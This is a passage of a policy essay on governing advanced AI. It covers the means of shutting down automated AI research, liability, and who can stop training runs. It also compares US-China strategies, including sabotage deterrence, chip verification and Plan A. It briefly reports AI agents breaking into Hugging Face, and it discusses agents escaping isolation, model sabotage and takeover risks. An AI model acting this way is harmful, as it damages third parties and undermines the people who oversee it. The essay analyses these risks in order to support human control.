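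Two of the proposals are meant to ensure that AI systems can be shut down. Chan and colleagues would require automated AI research to take place in secure, isolated environments, for instance on networks with no outside connection, so that switching off one site would switch off the whole system. Perez would require developers to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each place where it can be halted, and would give authorities emergency power over the companies that supply the infrastructure. Engineers have to build the isolated environments and the means of stopping agents before they are needed, since nobody can isolate a system that has already escaped.

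Companies could shut down their own experiments, but they have financial reasons not to. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Spread over five years, $517 billion would be about $280 million a day. A company that stopped one training run would lose far less than that, because it could still use the chips to serve customers. But investors who paid for growth would expect an explanation, and they would press hardest if the stop were long.

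### Paying for harm

Courts can act under existing law. According to Görgen, a legal advocacy organisation has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's anti-hacking law. The SAFE AI draft would go further and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Victims would then not have to argue that laws written for human hackers cover an AI agent's behaviour.

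Several generations of models can be released before a lawsuit is decided, so its outcome comes too late to guide any of them. Liability works mainly by changing what companies do beforehand. If a company expects to pay for a break-in by its agents, it has a reason to spend money on monitoring them.

Liability gives a company a weaker incentive as the possible harm grows, because the company can't pay more than it has. Anthropic was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion in September. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion runs an experiment with a 0.1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the company's expected payment is at most $2 billion, so it bears at most a tenth of the risk. It would pay nothing if the experiment killed everyone. Liability is therefore a good way to deal with careless agents but not with a takeover.

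Liability can also make companies more secretive. A company might avoid writing down an honest internal estimate of danger because someone could later use it as evidence in a lawsuit. Legislators could reduce this secrecy by giving some protection to companies that report problems promptly, and none to those that conceal them.

### Who can say no?

The power to stop a training run only helps if someone uses it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station and his clothes caught in the steps. Perez describes riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. Unlike pressing that button, stopping a training run requires permission and expertise, and the person who does it may lose their career.

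Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as people's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it. Under this definition, those people must also have something to lose if they fail to act. The researchers ask who inside and outside an organisation can do this, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check.

Ordinary employees can usually do only the first two of these. According to a *New York Times* report that Görgen cites, OpenAI staff warned managers, months before the Hugging Face attack, that nobody was monitoring the new models adequately during testing. They were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. At Toyota, any worker can pull a cord that stops the whole production line, and nobody may punish them for it. An AI company could copy this for the people who monitor its training runs. Stopping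 for a few hours would do little harm compared with missing a real problem.

Boards have more formal power, but one attempt to use it failed. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid". He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks whether Anthropic's governance is better. Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust can appoint a majority of the directors. The founders' votes protect them from shareholders who want to go faster. If the founders themselves want to go too fast, restraining them depends on the directors the trust has appointed, and nobody has seen those directors overrule a chief executive on safety. OpenAI's example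 suggests that they would also need the staff's support.

Outsiders are in a worse position. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most laboratories an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". This is true of METR at Anthropic and of the four assessors at OpenAI. Comparing them to bank supervisors therefore overstates their power, because a bank supervisor is backed by a regulator and a statute. But banking supervision also began as an agreement among the banks, and the law came later, so the present arrangements could be a first step towards legal supervision.

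*Who Can Say No?* gives the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move by an amount fixed in advance, so nobody has to make the decision in a panic. AI companies could also set a rule in advance that if building a model takes less time than checking the last one, the next training run doesn't start until the check is finished.

A good answer to these questions has to include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a way to stop that someone has used or tested. Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run meets this standard fairly well. It has a date and a length, and the chief executive defended it in public. But it shows only that the company's leaders can stop a run when they want to. A better test would be a drill in which someone else ordered a halt without warning and an outsider timed how long it took.

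Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to start by publishing who holds each of these powers, which requires no agreement from competitors and reveals nothing about how to build better models. A contract giving an outsider the power to stop would come next, and then a law. The contract is the most interesting step for 2027 because a company could sign one without waiting for Congress. For example, it might let METR delay a run by 30 days after finding evidence of sabotage. METR would then hold a great deal of power without answering to voters, so the contract would have to limit the grounds for a delay and let someone review the decision.

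### The case against new powers

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November outline "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The worry is that large companies support regulation because it hurts their smaller competitors. If an evaluation costs $50 million, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a company with $100 million spends half. Legislators can avoid most of this harm to smaller companies by applying the rules only to companies with enormous training runs.

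Capture can also happen without any law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they plan to launch by early 2027. Görgen complains that the companies that failed to contain their own agents would write the rules. Evaluators can be captured too. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire said no, but another evaluator might hesitate to criticize a possible buyer. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which should help if the periods are long enough.

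The danger of concentrated state power is more serious. A government that can approve or block every advanced model could favour companies that support the president, or demand a version that obeys him. Employing the evaluators would also give it inside knowledge of the most powerful technology in the country. These risks are a strong argument against giving one official wide discretion, but a weaker one against legislation as such, because the June order shows that the government can already take a model off the market without publishing its reasons. A statute granting this power would also limit it if it set clear criteria, put a time limit on emergency orders and provided for quick review by a court.

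Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead over China, and a wait that only American companies observed could use up most of that lead. This is an argument against long approval processes and strict speed limits, and it gets stronger as the lead shrinks. It hardly applies to reporting, embedded evaluators or a tested way to shut down an experiment, which delay a company little unless they uncover a problem. A government unsure how much to fear China could adopt those measures immediately and make the strictest limits depend on whether China accepted similar ones.

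## What can rival states do?

A government that slows its own companies still has to worry about foreign ones. Whether an American lead of six to twelve months over China matters depends on how fast AI improves. If capability doubles every year, a six-month lead means systems about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If it doubles every month, the same lead means systems 64 times as capable.

### Why a lead could start a war

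The best-known account of how such a lead could cause a war is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Meta. It distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A country might gain a weapon that leaves nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a rival's critical infrastructure. Or it might find every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, which would leave its rival unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack.

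A country that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to act while it still can. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Even Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, had proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. AI adds another motive, because a rival that lost control of its system would endanger everyone.

A simple calculation shows how little certainty an attacker might need. Let p be the probability that the rival's lead becomes decisive, q the probability that an attack now would prevent this, L the loss from being dominated, and C the cost of the resulting war. Attacking looks better than waiting if

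p × q × L > C

Suppose an attack would have a 50% chance of preventing permanent domination by a rival, and the war would be a tenth as bad as that domination. A leader who put the chance of domination without an attack above 20% would then prefer to attack.

This p is what a rival believes, so boasting can raise it. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* quotes Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991" for a world in which the United States and its allies permanently keep the kind of advantage they had after the Soviet Union fell. AI Frontiers calls this vision a mirage. But Chinese officials might believe in it, in which case American talk of a decisive lead would make an attack more likely even if no such lead was possible.

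Fear can also encourage cooperation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a game-theory study from the research organisation RAND (Root, 2026), finds that shared risks such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. A country gains less from winning the race if it might lose control of what it has built.

The table compares four strategies. RAND published Rideout in April 2026 and Freedom of Action in September. The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July.

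| Strategy | Goal | Mechanism | Main assumption | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage deterrence | No state can grab AI dominance | Rivals threaten to disable any project that tries | States can recognise a dangerous project in time | A false alarm starts a war |
| Rideout | Avoid disaster whatever course AI takes | A sturdier AI industry and defences against a rival's AI weapons | Other countries can withstand a rival's AGI | The rival's advantage grows too fast, or its AI escapes control |
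| Freedom of Action | Keep several strategies available | Safety research, monitoring, verification tools and crisis plans | There will be time to choose once more is known | The options expire before anyone uses them |
| Plan A | Delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread AI widely | A verified deal between the United States and China | Both countries want the deal for a decade | Regulators approve a dangerous system, or the deal collapses |

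### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call their strategy "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that raced for superintelligence would expect its rivals to wreck the project before it finished, so it would have little reason to try. The rivals could go through five steps:

1. **Espionage.** Spies read the developers' messages and find out what to target.
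2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers tamper with the training so that the model turns out disappointing. The Stuxnet computer worm secretly damaged Iran's nuclear programme in a similar way.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** Hackers disable a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. **Physical attacks.** Missiles or saboteurs destroy the data centre. The three authors think this is probably unnecessary.
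5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They believe this situation largely exists already, because data centres are so hard to defend. Burying a large one would take three to five times as long as building it normally and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

Michael Mazarr of RAND makes the main case against MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying is easy, and that at most companies one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough. They are probably right about access, but spies would still have to interpret what they found. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, found that much of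 its evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a foreign spy agency would see less and be more suspicious.

If an agency checks every month whether its rival has crossed the line, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is about 45%.

It is also unclear where the line would be. An obvious candidate is fully automated AI research, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion". But companies automate their research gradually. An attack seems premature when AI does 26% of the work, and may be too late when it does 95%. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come from a thousand small steps, none of which would justify a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what each level of sabotage means, and to let inspectors, perhaps AI ones, distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. These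 measures would help, but they require much of the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary.

The last objection is about escalation. According to Mazarr, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first. MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first, which could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

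Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states should expand their cyber weapons so that they don't need missiles, and build data centres far from cities. These measures make sabotage less deadly. Covert sabotage is the least likely to start a war because the victim may blame a software bug, but then the victim doesn't learn that racing is dangerous. For sabotage to deter anyone, the victim has to know who did it, which also gives the victim a reason to retaliate.

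MAIM is therefore more convincing as a description of what frightened governments might do than as a plan for keeping the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed it, doesn't predict that the standoff would last for decades. It argues that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, which would lead towards a verified agreement.

### Riding it out

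In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the most dangerous belief is that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy is meant to make that belief less plausible. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they change, rather than try to win the race to AGI or restrict its pace.

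Mazarr's own alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", is similar but more detailed. The United States would promise not to attack China's AI projects and would offer some transparency about its own. It would gather better intelligence, keep up in AI development, and disperse, harden and conceal parts of its computing infrastructure. It would also protect power grids, improve cybersecurity and train people to cope when systems fail. Any attacker would know that the country could withstand an attack and retaliate.

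Dispersal lowers q in the calculation above. If an attack has a 25% chance of working instead of 50%, a leader has to believe p is above 40%, rather than 20%, before attacking looks worthwhile. Good defences also lower p, because a country that can keep its grid running and its submarines hidden is harder to dominate.

These measures would be useful even if the race never became a crisis. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries compete to accumulate the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so good risk management could be an advantage. A country that recovers quickly from AI accidents can use AI in more places.

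Resilience depends on a rival's advantage growing slowly enough for defenders to adapt. Mazarr expects this because discoveries need testing and factories take time to build, but he could be wrong if AI research accelerates as sharply as some forecasters expect. Resilience measures such as a sturdier power grid also do little to stop a misaligned superintelligence, whichever country builds it.

Defence can also hinder an agreement. A state that hides and disperses its data centres is safer from attack, but its rival can no longer count them. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of fortified data centres could cause alarm, and they compare the problem to missile defences, which the superpowers limited by treaty in 1972. So it makes sense to start with defences that don't hide anything, such as better security for hospitals, water systems and military communications.

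### Buying options

RAND's Freedom of Action strategy is for a government that doesn't yet know which of these views is right. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises it in his newsletter, *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). RAND considers seven possible strategies for the United States, including leading AI development and suppressing everyone else's, developing safe superintelligence jointly with China, agreeing to a verified global halt, and building remote, self-sustaining settlements in case everything else fails. The best choice depends on five questions that nobody can answer yet.

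| Question | If the answer is yes | If it is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to being too dangerous? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Build and deploy it | Restrain it or protect people in other ways |
| Can states cooperate to hold back? | Cooperative strategies become available | Restraint requires coercion |
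| Can one state gain a decisive lead and keep it? | Going alone may make sense | Nobody can dictate terms to the world |
| Can controls on technology suppress AI programmes? | States can enforce a halt | Some will continue while others stop |

Until the answers are clearer, RAND recommends that the United States invest in four things: AI safety and public benefits, a security system that can monitor AI and verify agreements, national security agencies that are ready for AI, and the ability of citizens, companies and officials to respond to a crisis. An earlier RAND paper, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), similarly argued that people need both a way of living with AI that leaves them in control of their lives and enough stability between states to build it.

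The case for buying options is strong when they are cheap. Suppose tools for verifying an agreement cost $5 billion, and there is a 10% chance that the government will want them. Buying them is worthwhile if having them ready then is worth more than $50 billion, less than 0.2% of what the American economy produces in a year.

Some options undermine others. If the United States prepares to suppress foreign AI programmes, China may become less willing to discuss joint control. Options also expire. For example, a global halt is much harder to enforce once dozens of countries can train dangerous systems. The strategy would be more useful if it named the evidence that should trigger each choice. Without that, officials could keep paying for all the options and never use one. Clark thinks the United States isn't yet following anything like this strategy. He compares current policy to spending everything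 on a faster engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

### A deal in 2029

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the most detailed proposal for an agreement. It takes the form of a scenario, and its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. They call the recommended course Plan A, and stress that it is what they think should happen, not what they expect. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal. Events go like this instead:

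- **2029.** The United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion and to make AI research public.
- **Early 2030s.** Companies train stronger systems in monitored data centres, under a limit on capabilities that both countries raise together. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.
- **Mid-2030s.** Development pauses at about the level of the best human experts, and vast numbers of these systems work on alignment.
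- **2040.** Developers build superintelligence, once they are very confident that they can align it.

Openness is meant to let safety researchers check one another's work, prevent any company from secretly choosing what its AI values, and help rivals spot dangerous experiments. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo compares this with auditors who visit once a month. A company could do a lot between visits and persuade a few overworked officials that a risky project was harmless. If it had to publish its research logs as it worked, competitors would have the skill and the motive to object.

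### Counting the chips

The United States and China would not need to trust each other, because AI depends on large numbers of specialised chips. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for Plan A, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the two countries would use this:

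1. They take joint control of the supply of new chips by placing inspectors in the few factories that can make them. The factories sell only to licensed customers.
2. They find the existing chips. Most are in huge data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and sales records lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of them.
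3. They move the chips to licensed sites, where each country can inspect the other's.
4. They install equipment that shows what the chips are doing. Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to have this ready.

Kokotajlo's team estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and the monitoring perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten methods in three groups: those a state can use alone, those that need access for inspectors, and those that need special features in the chips. For instance, a chip could show roughly where it is by answering a coded signal. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else, so inspectors would still need to visit.

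### Finding a hidden project

The remaining 1.5% is the obvious worry. The AI Futures Project worked through a case in which the Chinese Communist Party smuggles chips into a secret data centre under a hydroelectric power station. The location would help hide the centre's power use, because 100,000 H100-type chips would need about 140 megawatts with cooling, and an unexplained demand that large would attract attention anywhere else. Investigators could compare sales records with the chips at licensed sites, look for unusual power use and excavation, and protect whistleblowers.

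A hidden project might still escape detection, so the authors rely on it being slow. They estimate that ten times as many chips make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If that relationship also holds for small projects, a secret project with 1.5% of the world's chips would take about 19 years to achieve an explosion that would take a year with all the rest. This fits Alexander's report that the danger is more than a decade away.

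But if it would take only a month in the open, the hidden project would need about 19 months. Kokotajlo replies that anyone who fears this should fear the present race even more, because companies with enormous data centres could do the same in weeks. He is right, but that doesn't make the deal safe. The hidden project could also copy published research, and better chips and algorithms would make it faster every year.

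Scattered consumer devices are a smaller problem. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run spread over several locations reached about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model and used specialised chips. Training a leading model on ordinary devices might take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, and no government could recruit that many in secret.

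### Destroying each other's data centres

If the deal broke down after several years, the United States and China would both have far more chips than when they signed it. Plan A addresses this through "mutually assured compute destruction". American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them a code, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. The countries would also build new data centres within each other's reach, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Either side could shut down the other's data centres without bombing its cities.

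Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks this is the weakest part of the plan. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he calculates that the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the plan's own estimate, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The other side would have to notice the violation, decide what to do and destroy the chips before the explosion was over.

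Davidson worries most about whether China would decide to destroy American data centres after an American violation. As in a nuclear standoff, it might hold back because the other side would retaliate, in this case by destroying China's own data centres. China might also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would be a large part of the economy. The exchange would also leave China further behind, because each country would keep its pre-deal computing power in storage, and destroying the rest would increase America's advantage from less than two to one to ten to one.

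Kokotajlo acknowledges that the losses would be huge, and thinks they should be, so that nobody destroys data centres over a trade dispute. He thinks a country would accept those losses to stop something terrifying and use ordinary diplomacy for anything less. But this works only if governments judge the danger correctly, and his greatest fear is that regulators will approve something they should have stopped.

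Davidson would rather ban new data centres and chip factories at first, and let capabilities grow slowly through better software. If the deal broke down, there would then be fewer spare chips. The drawback is that new algorithms are hard to ban once people know them, and models built with them may be harder to align than larger versions of familiar models. Kokotajlo calls the proposal "a very reasonable alternative". Another advantage is that governments can easily allow more data centres later but would struggle to get rid of them.

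### Would both countries sign it?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that Plan A has detailed rules for monitoring and destroying computers but almost none for settling disagreements. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators approve it, American regulators are alarmed, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree on a ban. A government would hardly let a rival disable much of its economy without knowing what would have to happen first. One of the scenario's authors replied that an imperfect arrangement would still be better than a race, and invited suggestions. A joint technical panel and a temporary halt during disputes would be a start.

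The essay also questions whether China would want the deal. The scenario assumes that China will be behind and afraid of falling further back. But China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and many other things, and its leaders may not believe that an eight-month American lead in AI could ruin them. The author replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to sign. That is true, but the two countries may never want the deal at the same time.

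Privacy is another concern, since inspectors could technically read almost anything people ask an AI. Under the limits described in the essay, only about one-millionth of the permitted computing power would come with a firm guarantee that nobody stores users' requests. The scenario's author said the plan could work with a much larger share, and that surveillance would be worse if a few companies or governments controlled AI in secret. Because a monitoring system built to prevent one kind of permanent power could help create another, the larger share seems well worth the extra work for inspectors.

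### Plans B, C, D and S

Kokotajlo's team compares Plan A with four other courses the United States could take:

- **Plan D:** companies race as fast as they can.
- **Plan C:** the United States uses its lead for safety, but slows by no more than a few months so that it stays ahead of China.
- **Plan B:** it does the same and also sabotages Chinese AI to gain more time.
- **Plan S:** countries shut down the development of more advanced AI.

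The authors rank Plan A first, and at least one of them puts Plan S second, well above Plans B, C and D. In their short scenarios for those three plans, negotiations fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. This is a useful warning to American officials who think of verification only as something China would have to accept.

Plan S has a strong claim to be the better choice because it is simpler and regulators would not have to judge every year whether each new system was safe. Kokotajlo's main objection is that a shutdown wouldn't last, and that by the time it ended, the world would have had less help from advanced AI in solving alignment. He also worries that a secret project could eventually overtake a world that had stopped development.

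But Plan A has to last too. One of its authors guesses that such a deal has a 35% to 40% chance of dissolving or being badly weakened within five years. If the annual risk stayed constant, the chance would be about 60% over ten years, and Plan A needs to last eleven. A failed shutdown would also leave fewer dangerous systems behind than a failed Plan A. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether expert-level AI would make the deal more stable and alignment much easier, and neither is certain.

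Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

He now favours starting with a domestic rule. The United States could require AI companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and 20% for research and training, which now take up perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. If he is right that much of China's progress comes from copying American ideas, the slowdown would shrink the American lead less quickly than one would expect from a simple count of months. Washington could then invite China to adopt the same rule.

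### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Real diplomacy is much less ambitious. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026 but reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments did announce regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

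The White House calls its talks with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and China calls them the "AI Dialogue". The names differ because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains. Both governments said the next exchange would take place by the end of November. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reported that they were still developing a direct channel for alerting each other to incidents and planned to share good practices for testing advanced models.

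The disagreement became public again a week later, when Trump rejected global AI regulation and Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi's call is easier to make than to carry out, since China has not opened its data centres to American inspectors either.

Even so, the incident channel could prevent a disaster. Suppose a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese power companies, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Chinese officials would have to decide within hours whether the United States had attacked them. A call that identified the agents and explained how to block them could stop China from retaliating. Over the longer term, shared testing methods would help the two governments agree on what level of capability is dangerous, which they can't do if they measure it differently.

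### Countries without leading AI companies

Most countries have no company that could build the first AGI, but they would still suffer from a war or a takeover. Some have considerable bargaining power. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and a country that hosted foreign data centres could inspect them or cut their power. Kokotajlo thinks Mongolia, for example, could demand money, part ownership and a say in how AI develops. If Canadians objected to hosting a site that troops might one day seize, he would look for another country.

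Under Plan A, countries other than the United States and China would go from about 12% of the world's computing power to 45% by 2040. They would get access to the best AI and a share of the wealth, but Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and says the deal doesn't strictly need them. They would still depend on the two governments, which could destroy most of that computing power.

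Chip-making and host countries would do better to bargain together and early. They could ask for a formal vote on raising the capability limit, places on the inspection teams and direct access to the incident channel. The United States and China will have more reason to agree while they still need factories, sites and inspectors that both sides can accept.
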